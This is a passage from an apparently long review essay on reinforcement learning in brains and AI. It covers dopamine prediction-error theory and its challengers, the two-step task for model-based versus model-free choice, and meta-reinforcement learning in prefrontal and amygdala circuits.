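Natural dopamine release shows something similar. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine levels followed errors in these predictions and, later, errors in predicting reward. The first stage involved no reward or value, so every term of the TD formula is zero and the basic theory predicts no dopamine response.

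Dudhabhate and Costa count findings of this kind among the strongest challenges to the theory. They discuss the possibility that dopamine carries prediction errors about more than reward. If so, error correction is the part of the theory that has held up best, and the claim that the errors concern only value is in doubt.

### Varied responses in a virtual maze

The early experiments used simple tasks, and most of the neurons responded alike. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings of dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* reports that Daw had expected the standard model to explain the data easily. But some neurons responded to things the mice saw, others to movement, and others to the mental demands of the task.

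In 2024 Daw, Witten and their colleagues proposed a model in which each dopamine neuron receives input from only part of the brain, and so computes an error based on only some features of the situation. The original theory treats all dopamine neurons as receiving the same prediction. In the new model, a neuron that receives input about position responds when position changes the expected reward, while its neighbour may respond to a visual cue. Together the neurons still supply a complete reward prediction error. The model thus explains why they respond differently in a maze but can respond alike when juice arrives unexpectedly. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objects that the model matches the general shape of the recorded responses but not their exact size.

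The model was built after the maze data were collected, so it reconciles the old theory with them but doesn't yet add much evidence for it. It also doesn't explain some of the variety in dopamine signals. Dopamine neurons that send fibres to the tail of the striatum respond to threats rather than reward, and other work has found dopamine signals for the speed of learning, for errors in a songbird's song and for different parts of the range of possible rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa place the clearest reward prediction errors in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum.

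### The retrospective account

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a different theory, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In TD learning, an animal sees a cue and predicts what will follow, whereas in ANCCR it looks back for a cause after something important happens. Namboodiri's example, in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, is a person who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant, searches their memory for the cause, and avoids the restaurant afterwards. On this account, a dopamine burst marks an event as important enough to start the search.

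The two theories predict similar dopamine bursts in ordinary conditioning tasks, so Jeong and colleagues looked for situations where the predictions differ. In one test, they repeatedly gave mice sugar at unpredictable times. The classic model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink with repetition, as the animal comes to expect sugar in that setting. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, which is what happened. The group ran eleven such tests, and ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all of them.

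Joe Paton, who directs the neuroscience programme at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, replied that the experiments refuted only one version of TD learning. His own group ran the same tests and found that versions with suitable settings could explain most of the data. Samuel Gershman said that he would drop the prediction-error theory if the evidence against it were compelling enough, but he did not think it was.

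Namboodiri accepts that other versions may fit, but points out that no single version fits everything. His main example is the "ramp", a steady rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which researchers first reported in 2013. Under the original theory, a ramp should disappear with training, because a positive error late in the approach raises the value of the moments before it, and the higher value then cancels the error. Gershman showed in 2014 that a ramp can persist if the animal's estimate of value rises more and more steeply near the goal. According to Namboodiri, this fix requires the animal to hold biased estimates and correct them with a separate mechanism, so it amounts to a new theory under the old name. He also doubts that a brain could track the time since every cue that might matter, as the row of signals in the 1997 model requires.

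This is a serious objection to the claim that TD learning explains everything dopamine does. If TD learning has to be revised to fit each new result, the fit is weak evidence for it. The objection is weaker against the original finding, because no part of the formula in the table above can be adjusted to turn a dip into a burst. Paton's reply would be stronger if one version, with its settings fixed in advance, passed all eleven tests.

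### A circuit that computes the difference

Until recently, all this evidence concerned the output of dopamine neurons. No one knew whether or where the brain performed the subtraction in the TD formula. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for it in the connections between the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons.

They first trained five mice to associate an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a natural reward. During training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the expected stimulation did not come. Both changes were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons, a type of striatal cell, became more active after the odour and stayed active until the stimulation was due, much as would be expected if they encoded a prediction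 of value.

The more direct test used mice with no training. The researchers stimulated the mice's D1 neurons in seven different patterns, some steady and some rising or falling, and measured the dopamine neurons' response. During steady stimulation, the dopamine neurons fired a burst at the start and their firing dipped at the end, as expected of cells that compare the present with the recent past. If they had merely relayed their input, their firing would have shown a steady increase.

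During steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its background level, as the TD formula predicts. With no reward (r = 0) and a constant value V, the error is γV − V, or −(1 − γ)V. This is negative whenever γ is below 1, and its size grows with V, just as the dopamine responses grew with stronger stimulation. If the circuit measured only change, dopamine would have returned to its background level. From the size of the effect, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier mouse study had found 0.56, and another about 0.9.

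They also tested the circuit's role with ordinary water rewards by temporarily silencing the nucleus accumbens in trained mice. The dopamine response to the cue shrank and the response to expected water grew sharply, while the response to unexpected water stayed the same. This is the pattern expected if silencing removes V from the formula and leaves r.

Mesa (2026) reported reactions to the work that June in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Daw said it strengthened the prediction-error model. Namboodiri replied that it did not entirely rule out ANCCR, which also involves comparing the present with the previous moment. Kauê Costa, a co-author of the 2026 history, noted that the experimenters had measured changes in the animals' facial movements but had not shown that the stimulation altered their choices.

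The experiment makes it much less likely that the formula matches the recordings by coincidence, since the animals had learned nothing that could have shaped their responses to fit it. But the circuit would presumably perform the same subtraction on any signal the D1 neurons sent it, whether or not that signal represented value. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the brain computes the error than of what the error is about, which is the question the experiments with neutral cues raised.

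The dopamine case is a sound precedent within limits. An algorithm that engineers devised for their own purposes describes one dopamine pathway well in simple tasks, and this description has passed tests that could have refuted it. The algorithm does not describe all dopamine neurons or all learning about reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect that researchers will either improve the TD framework substantially or abandon it.

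### Whether the finding changed AI

The dopamine finding came too late to influence the design of TD learning. By 1992 a program that used TD learning was playing strong backgammon. Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that real-world applications of TD models already "abound".

Later influence of the dopamine finding on AI is harder to rule out, but there is little sign of it. Dudhabhate and Costa describe how the finding changed neuroscience and gave psychiatrists new ways to think about addiction and schizophrenia. They also list successes of TD learning in backgammon, chess and more recent AI systems, but they do not trace any change in an algorithm to dopamine. Montague had a motive to claim such a change, but he says only that DeepMind's game-playing programs learn the same kind of value function that he and his colleagues had found in brains. He adds that people at the company knew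 some of the work.

The 1997 article contained a warning that engineers might have used. Because the error is a single number, it does not show which reward was better than expected, and an animal that learns from the error alone might approach food when thirsty. The article suggested that other brain systems must supply the missing detail. Neither history reports that this observation led anyone to redesign a learning program. The finding may still have encouraged AI researchers to keep working on reinforcement learning, but that would have affected only their confidence in an algorithm they already had.

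## The two-step task and model-based choice in humans

TD learning stores a number for how good an action has been, without recording what made it good. A rat that learns this way to press a lever for food ends up with a high value for pressing, but that value contains no information about the food. If the food later makes the rat ill, the value of pressing stays high until the rat presses again and finds the result worse than expected. Computer scientists call such methods model-free. A model-based method learns which situation each action leads to and what reward is available there, then uses this model to calculate the value of each action at the time of choice.

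Psychologists already drew a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. An action is goal-directed if the animal stops doing it when the outcome loses its appeal, and habitual if the animal keeps doing it. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that this was the same as the computer scientists' distinction between model-free and model-based methods. On their theory, habits come from model-free learning in the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum, and goal-directed actions come from model-based planning in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex.

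### Why a brain might have both

The evidence came from experiments on rats. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by feeding them to the rats beforehand or by pairing them with illness, and then gives the rats access to the lever again. No food arrives during this test, so the rats cannot learn anything new about the results of pressing.

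Moderately trained rats press a lever less when they no longer want the food it delivers, so they must be using knowledge of what the lever produces. After long training, rats keep pressing, but those that have lost the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum still press less. Damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats keep working for food they no longer want.

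Daw, Niv and Dayan explained this pattern by asking when each method would be more accurate. Planning makes full use of experience, because one discovery about the food immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. But a planner must search through a chain of consequences, and they assumed that each step adds some error. Stored values need no search, but they take many trials to become accurate because TD learning passes information back gradually. In their theory, the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one.

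In their simulations, planning controlled the lever press early in training and stored values took over later. Planning kept control of entering the food tray, which is only one step from the reward. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities. Real rats behave similarly in both cases, though there is less evidence about the food tray. The theory explained many known results with one principle, but it was meant to capture only their general pattern. Devaluation is also a coarse test of the theory, since each animal's preferences change only once.

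### One trial of the two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that tests people for both kinds of learning on every trial. The participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time. For B the odds are reversed. Each screen offers a choice between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. The 70/30 odds never change, and the researchers told participants so. They also told them that each first choice favoured one screen, but not which one.

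Suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5 and the learner corrects a fifth of each error. The participant chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, picks a symbol there and wins a reward of 1.

A simple model-free learner credits the choice that came before the win. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and B stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

A model-based learner raises the value of the winning blue symbol from 0.5 to 0.6, then works out which first choice is more likely to lead back to it:

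value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It therefore tends to switch to B, even though it just won after choosing A. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each of the four possible results of a trial.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
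| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

### Mixed choices and mixed error signals

Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. Their choices showed signs of both kinds of learning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Both effects were highly significant across the group, although individuals varied. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model in which each participant's choices depended on a weighted average of model-free and model-based values. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

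The model-free part of the hybrid could learn about the first choice from the money itself or, as in one-step TD learning, from the value of the screen that the choice led to. The participants' choices suggested a mixture of these two sources as well.

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Earlier studies had found activity resembling a reward prediction error in the ventral striatum, and researchers generally attributed it to dopamine and model-free learning. If they were right, this signal should not reflect the 70/30 structure, even in people who took it into account when choosing.

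To test this, Daw and colleagues calculated the model-free error at each point in every participant's session, and the difference between that error and the one model-based predictions would have given. This difference explained a significant part of the striatal activity beyond what the model-free error explained, which it should not have done if the striatum were purely model-free. The model-based share of the signal also tended to be larger in people whose choices were more model-based.

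The researchers acknowledged that this result fit poorly with the theory of two separate systems. It was also puzzling because a planner doesn't need this kind of error. A planner has to learn where actions lead and what immediate reward they bring, but it doesn't store a total of future reward that needs correcting. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help to train habits. A model-based critic could train a model-free actor, which would store the actions that planning favoured and later repeat them without planning.

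fMRI could not confirm this. The blood-oxygen signal in the striatum reflects input from the cortex and local activity as well as dopamine, so the model-based part may have had nothing to do with dopamine.

### Habits that look like plans

In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) describe the task as a widely accepted gold standard for measuring the two kinds of learning, but its results are harder to interpret than the table suggests.

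One difficulty with the task is that planning does not lead to more wins. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated model-based and model-free learners, each tuned to win as often as possible. The model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Simulations by Kool and colleagues in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off* (2016) also showed that planning did not improve accuracy. A participant who plans only some of the time may therefore be able to plan more but have no reason to make the effort. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use.

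Akam and colleagues also studied a simplified task in which planning is worthwhile. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, each second screen has only one option, and one screen gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20% until the two rates swap. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4%. But these changes also caused the standard analysis to show signs of planning in the model-free learner, which does not plan.

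This happened because a learner that strongly prefers one option has usually found the better one, and the better option more often leads to a common transition with a win or a rare transition without a win. The learner repeats its choice after these events because it already preferred that option before the trial. An extra term in the analysis removes the error. In the original task, the effect was so weak that Akam and colleagues did not think it undermined the existing human studies.

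A cleverer kind of habit is harder to rule out. Imagine a participant who learns four rules:

- after a win on pink, choose A
- after a win on blue, choose B
- after no win on pink, choose B
- after no win on blue, choose A

These rules reproduce the model-based column of the table exactly. But a model-free learner can acquire them by treating the result of the last trial as a cue, much as a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on. It doesn't need to predict where A or B will lead.

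A learner that follows these rules reacts only to the last trial, so an analysis that includes earlier trials can distinguish it from a planner. But Akam and colleagues described another learner that still looks like a planner in that analysis. It uses many trials to estimate which screen is currently more rewarding, and has a fixed habit for each possibility. In the simplified task it won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's in both versions. The researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a detailed model of each to the choices.

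These shortcuts are a bigger concern for animals, which need long training, than for people who hear the rules in advance. Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence of planning in these people. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for mice that blocks the shortcuts by occasionally swapping where each first choice usually leads. After a swap, a fixed rule such as "win on pink, choose A" gives the wrong answer, but a planner can adjust by updating its model.

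### Plans that look like habits

Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can appear partly model-free.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, their short account of the work, explains that they came across this while investigating habits, when they found effects of reward that neither kind of learning could produce. Suspecting that participants had misunderstood the task, they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions, about a magic carpet in one version and a spaceship in the other. The probabilities of transition and reward stayed the same as in 2011.

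The two versions had 21 and 24 participants. Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster compares the weight on model-based values in these groups with the weight in the original study and in a 206-person replication by Kool and colleagues.

| Version of the task | Median model-based weight | Range of the middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2011 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues, 2016 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
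| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with false beliefs. One wrongly believed that choosing a certain first symbol halved the value of everything on the next screen. Another learned much less from what happened after rare transitions. Neither used model-free learning, but the standard analysis classified both as hybrids.

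The spaceship task tested this more directly. Different opening displays could mean the same thing, so a model-free learner rewarded after one display should not have transferred what it learned to another. Participants' remaining tendency to repeat rewarded choices was similar across such displays, which suggests that it came from an incorrect model of the task rather than from habit.

The size of the instruction effect is uncertain. When other researchers gave the magic-carpet story to 59 people, they again found a mixture of the two strategies, even after excluding participants who failed questions about the rules. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) first gave participants a variant of the task without explaining it. Rewards made them more likely to repeat whatever they had just done, and only a minority learned to plan from experience. Explaining the structure then greatly increased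 planning. Confusion probably accounts for part of the model-free pattern in earlier studies, but people who don't know how a task works also seem to fall back on repeating whatever was rewarded.

### Two labels for many processes

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that neither model-free nor model-based learning is a basic unit of the mind. To plan, people have to recognise their situation, keep a goal in mind, remember which actions lead to which outcomes, find a route and follow it. If any of these steps fails, they may repeat what worked before, and an experimenter who considers only two explanations will classify their behaviour as model-free.

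Both methods also need a way to turn a taste or a coin into an amount of reward, and a rule for when to try something unfamiliar. Some behaviour may involve neither method. A person who remembers only the last trial, repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss, can be hard to distinguish from a model-free learner.

Collins and Cockburn also question the 2005 theory's link between model-free learning and habits. People who score as more model-based tend to show more goal-directed behaviour in other tests, but researchers have struggled to connect model-free scores with habits. Strong habits are also hard to produce in the laboratory, even though experimenters easily find model-free behaviour there.

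Even so, researchers still routinely use the distinction. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports a mean model-based weight of 0.63 and describes it as the usual mixture of model-based and model-free choice. The weight was unrelated to the disorder's severity. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* still presents the task as a measure of habitual versus goal-directed choice.

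### Mice that infer a hidden state

There is evidence from mice for the habit-like learner that keeps track of which side is rewarded more often. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice on a version of the two-step task. A mouse first chose left or right. Each choice led to one port, upper or lower, 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. For a stretch of trials, the upper port might give a reward 80% of the time and the lower one 20%. Later the chances would reverse or become equal. Which port was better was a hidden state, meaning the mouse could not see it but could infer it from its rewards.

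Similarly, people behave differently on a Saturday because they know what day it is, not because they have relearned the value of going to work.

After a win, the mice behaved as the model-based column predicts, repeating their first choice if the transition had been common and tending to switch if it had been rare. Planning and inferring the hidden state could both produce these choices, so the researchers looked at dopamine. A standard model-based learner keeps a separate value for each port, so a win at the upper port does not change the value of the lower one. A mouse that knows the ports are linked should conclude from the same win that the lower port is probably poor. After a win at one port, the dopamine response to arriving at the other port on the next trial was smaller, as expected if the mice were inferring the hidden state.

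The signal also behaved like a prediction error in other respects. To test whether dopamine was updating the values behind the next choice, the researchers used light to activate the dopamine neurons of seven more mice on some trials. Activating them just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Activating them when the mouse learned whether it had won, which was when natural dopamine responses were largest, had no detectable effect on the next choice. The data favoured no effect over a reward-like effect by about 20 to 1. Silencing dopamine neurons at the same moment in another seven mice made no difference either. Both methods worked in control tests, where activation encouraged an action the mouse had just performed and silencing discouraged it.

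This does not contradict Steinberg's experiment, in which artificial dopamine bursts helped rats learn about a new cue. The mice already knew the two-step task well. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a network model that shows how dopamine could matter for learning a task but not for each later choice. One part, representing the cortex, learned to predict what it would observe next. Another, representing the basal ganglia (the striatum and connected structures), used reward prediction errors to learn which actions to take.

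After training the model, the researchers held all its connections fixed, and it still adapted when the better port changed, because activity in the cortical part carried a memory of recent wins. The model also explains why the timing of the stimulation mattered. A burst of dopamine at the upper port strengthens the tendency to poke that port when it lights up, but doesn't affect the choice between left and right at the start of the next trial.

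### The precedent, and the idea of a single reward-trained system

Before the 2005 theory, psychologists lacked a version of the contrast between habits and goals that made numerical predictions. The theory guided research on human choice for more than a decade. One of its predictions, that the striatal error signal would be purely model-free, failed its first test, which Daw and colleagues ran in 2011. The flaws in the task itself took longer to emerge. Critics found many of them by simulating reinforcement learning agents, so the borrowed mathematics that had inspired the research also helped to correct it. Even so, the task supports Niv's warning that different learning processes can lead to similar choices.

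The findings also complicate the idea that human values come from a single system trained by reward, which in its simplest form says that people pursue whatever reward has strengthened in the past. A record of past rewards would not be enough to predict two of the changes in behavior. Feher da Silva and Hare changed how people chose by telling them a story, without changing the odds or rewards. Moderately trained rats stop pressing a lever for food that has made them ill, even though pressing itself has never had a bad result.

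A more careful version of the idea is still possible. Planning requires a way to decide which outcomes are worth reaching, and reward may have trained that part too. Reward might even train the planning itself, since a simulated network that learns only from reward can produce the model-based pattern in this task. Byrnes's theory avoids the simplest version of the idea because it describes the brain as planning with a learned model of the world.

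The two-step task cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measures how people pursue a goal that the experimenter has chosen. The two learners in the table differ only in how they pursue the same coin, and neither column explains why a person would want the money.

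## Meta-reinforcement learning as a theory of the prefrontal cortex

A network that learns only from reward can come to choose like a planner on the two-step task. This finding grew out of AI research on a practical problem with deep reinforcement learning, which needed enormous amounts of practice and usually produced systems that were good at only one kind of task. In November 2016 two groups published much the same remedy. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, came from DeepMind, and *RL²*, by Yan Duan and colleagues, came from Berkeley and OpenAI.

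Both groups used a recurrent network, whose activity at each step feeds into the next and can therefore serve as memory. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a long series of related tasks. Afterwards the network could learn new tasks of the same kind even with its connection weights frozen, although networks normally learn by changing their weights. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow reinforcement learning produces a network that learns quickly by itself.

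### How a frozen network can learn

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a game with two levers, called arms, that each pay out with an unknown probability. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 of these games, each lasting 100 trials and each with new probabilities. On every trial the network received its last action, the reward that followed and the trial number, and it produced a probability of choosing each arm and an estimate of value. An actor-critic method used the prediction errors to make small changes to the weights. At the start of each game the researchers reset the network's activity, which erased its memory of the previous game, but they kept the weights.

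Left is the better arm in about half the games, so weights that always favour left gain nothing in the long run. The network earns more only if its weights make each choice depend on the results so far in that game. Training also encourages exploration, because it counts the reward over the whole game. Trying an unfamiliar arm may mean missing a reward now but lead to better choices later.

Suppose one arm always has a 75% chance of paying out and the other 25%, and the player doesn't know which is which. A win on the left is three times as likely if left is the better arm, and so is a loss on the right. Either result therefore triples the odds that left is better, while a loss on the left or a win on the right divides those odds by three. An ideal player needs to remember only one score, which goes up by 1 when a result favours left and down by 1 when it favours right.

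| Trial | Choice and result | Score afterwards | Chance that left is the good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | Left, no win | −1 | 25% |
| 2 | Right, no win | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | Right, win | −1 | 25% |
| 4 | Right, win | −2 | 10% |

The network's fixed weights can implement the rule for updating the score because that rule never changes, and its activity can hold the changing score. The network learns something like this rule without anyone programming it, because the training games share a structure. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes this as training giving the network a "prior" over tasks.

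Wang and colleagues tested their network on 300 new games with frozen weights. When the two arms' reward probabilities were unrelated, it lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such games, though more than the mathematically optimal method. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. These results average the best 5 of 100 training settings, so they show that the method can work well, but not how reliably. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had already trained recurrent networks to learn in this way, using correct answers where the 2016 work used rewards.

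### Dopamine as the trainer of the prefrontal cortex

This result might solve a puzzle that neuroscientists already had. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carry information about recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, which is most of what a system needs to learn from reward. But in the standard theory, dopamine already produces reward learning by changing connections in the striatum, so it was unclear why the brain would need a second system. Assigning model-free learning to dopamine and model-based learning to the prefrontal cortex did not fully solve the puzzle, because dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure.

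In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that one of these systems trains the other. Their theory has three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. This network receives information about recent actions and rewards, and produces choices and estimates of value.
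2. Dopamine carries a reward prediction error that adjusts the connections in this network by model-free reinforcement learning.
3. Animals face a series of related tasks, not a single isolated one.

Earlier research supported each premise. The new claim was that, when all three hold, dopamine trains the network until its activity carries out a second kind of reinforcement learning. Dopamine then drives learning mostly across many tasks, while changes in prefrontal activity account for most of the learning within a task.

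### Six simulations of known findings

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained versions of one simple network on six tasks from earlier experiments, and froze the weights before testing it.

| Earlier finding | Result in the network |
|---|---|
| Monkeys divide their choices between two targets according to how much juice each yields, and their prefrontal neurons carry the last choice, its reward and the targets' values | It divided its choices similarly, and its units carried the same information |
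| People learn faster when the chances of reward are unstable | It also learned faster, and about 37% of its units tracked the instability |
| When two targets swap roles and a monkey has seen the change at only one, its dopamine response to the other changes too | Its prediction errors changed in the same way |
| People and rats show model-based choices on the two-step task | It showed the same pattern |
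| After practice with many pairs of objects, monkeys need one trial to learn which of a new pair hides food | It learned new pairs of images in one trial |
| Blocking dopamine when a lever delivers food makes animals choose that lever less, and stimulating dopamine when the lever fails makes them choose it more | Its choices shifted similarly when the researchers altered its error signal |

The fifth finding comes from an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, published in 1949, that gave rise to the phrase "learning to learn". A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The objects' positions varied, but the food stayed under the same object for six trials, and then Harlow introduced two new objects. The first choice with each new pair had to be a guess. After that, a practised monkey stayed with the object it had chosen if it had found food there and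 switched if it hadn't, so it was right from the second trial onwards.

The simulated network reached the same level from images on a virtual screen, with learning curves much like the monkeys'. But those curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest performance. Training by reward could produce one-trial learning, but most runs fell short of this level.

On the two-step task, a model-free method set the network's weights, yet the trained network tended to switch its first choice after a rare transition and a win, as a planner would. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm and had almost no relation to those of a model-free one. This arguably makes the network too good a planner to match people, because the striatal signals that Daw and colleagues measured were a mixture of the two. The network's choices also don't prove that it looks ahead.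 The habit-like learner described by Akam and colleagues makes very similar choices by keeping track of the better screen, and a recurrent network could do the same in its activity.

For the sixth finding, Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave the network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. In this version, dopamine both trains the prefrontal cortex and carries information about recent results to it. Changing the error shifted the network's next choices even though its weights were fixed. Under the standard theory, the same shift in an animal would mean that dopamine had changed the connections between the animal's neurons.

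### What the simulations could not show

All six findings were known before the simulations. Wang and Kurth-Nelson aimed to reproduce their general pattern and did not fit the model closely to the data. They also trained the network to earn as much reward as possible on these tasks. Practised animals earn a lot of reward too, so any sufficiently capable learner might end up behaving like them, whatever its mechanism. For example, one-trial learning is the best possible performance in Harlow's task.

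The theory's main advantage at this stage was that a single network design and training method produced all six effects. Earlier researchers had proposed special mechanisms for some of them, such as the faster learning in unstable conditions. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* extends the list with a more recent simulation. It deals with recordings from macaques' orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, where activity alternated between the values of two options while the animals decided. Like the findings behind the original six simulations, these recordings already existed before the simulation was made.

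Wang and Kurth-Nelson also made testable predictions. If dopamine trains the prefrontal network, disrupting phasic dopamine while an animal first learns a task should interfere with the development of model-based choice. If dopamine neurons receive information about the task from the prefrontal network, disabling that network should remove the model-based part of their signal. The first prediction is more distinctive because it concerns how the animal acquires its fast way of learning.

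### Blocking plasticity in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test so far. Mice chose between two water spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely to receive water, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a side. Simulated networks also improved, although their weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials.

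The theory implies that changes in connections should matter while mice acquire this skill, and that activity should matter when they use it. To test the first part, Hattori and colleagues gave five mice a light-activated protein that blocks an enzyme needed for strengthening connections. The researchers switched the protein on in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, over 30 sessions. These mice learned to use recent rewards more slowly than five control mice. The same treatment had no detectable effect on the choices of five mice that were already experts.

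The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice before the choice on about 13% of trials. On those trials the mice largely stopped using their reward history and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. They mostly recovered on the following trials.

Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a network and an animal. The block didn't impair expert mice, which suggests that they weren't learning from each trial by strengthening orbitofrontal connections. Silencing the region after training had a clear effect, which suggests that it mattered beyond training. But the block didn't stop every kind of change in connections, so some other kind may have contributed to the experts' choices.

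The mice also differed from the networks. Water delivered to a spout stayed there until the mouse licked it, so revisiting a neglected side was a good strategy. The networks learned to exploit this, but the mice did not. More importantly for the theory, Hattori and colleagues manipulated connections and activity in the cortex, not dopamine. They showed that slow changes in connections support fast learning through activity, but did not test whether dopamine's prediction errors drive those changes.

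### Tests from 2026

*Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning* (Lee, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in a different part of the brain. Mice learned that one odour predicted water and another did not. This pairing stayed fixed for some mice and reversed in the middle of every session for others.

Mice new to the task needed about 80 trials to make most of the adjustment to a newly rewarded odour. After repeated swaps, they needed two or three. Mice in the changing version had forgotten which odour was which after one day, or even after a five-minute pause within a session, whereas mice in the stable version still remembered after an eight-day break. This would be expected if mice in the stable version stored values in lasting connections and those in the changing version held them in neural activity, which fades.

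To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues injected the basolateral amygdala, a region beneath the cortex involved in learning about reward and threat, with a drug that blocks the strengthening of connections between neurons. The drug impaired mice on their first day of the stable task but had no effect on mice already expert at the changing task. Silencing the region impaired both groups.

The expert mice could also change their expectations about an odour they had not smelled since the swap. In mice trained with odours that always swapped together, learning about one odour changed their response to the other. Mice trained with unrelated odours showed almost no such effect. So the fast learning reflected the structure of the training tasks, as in the bandit example.

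This supports meta-reinforcement learning as a mechanism but weakens the claim that it belongs to the prefrontal cortex. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had suggested that it might arise only in the loop through that region. However, Lee and colleagues leave open the possibility that the amygdala receives information about the current context from the orbitofrontal cortex. They also let their model's weights change throughout. The model at first relied on those changes to learn values, but after repeated swaps it could do without them. Fast learning through activity therefore doesn't require frozen weights, though freezing them helps reveal it. This is useful because the connections in real brains presumably never freeze.

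In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule. Food became scarcer in a patch of the maze while a rat stayed there, and recovered after it left. On the first day, finding food weakened the neural signal for leaving the patch. By days five to seven, the signal grew stronger even after a reward, because the rats had learned that the patch was running out. In three of the four rats, the signal also fell more sharply when the rat returned to a patch, before it knew whether it would find food. Sun and colleagues show that prefrontal activity changes along with the way an animal learns from reward, but they did not test what caused the change in activity.

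### Does reward or prediction train the cortex?

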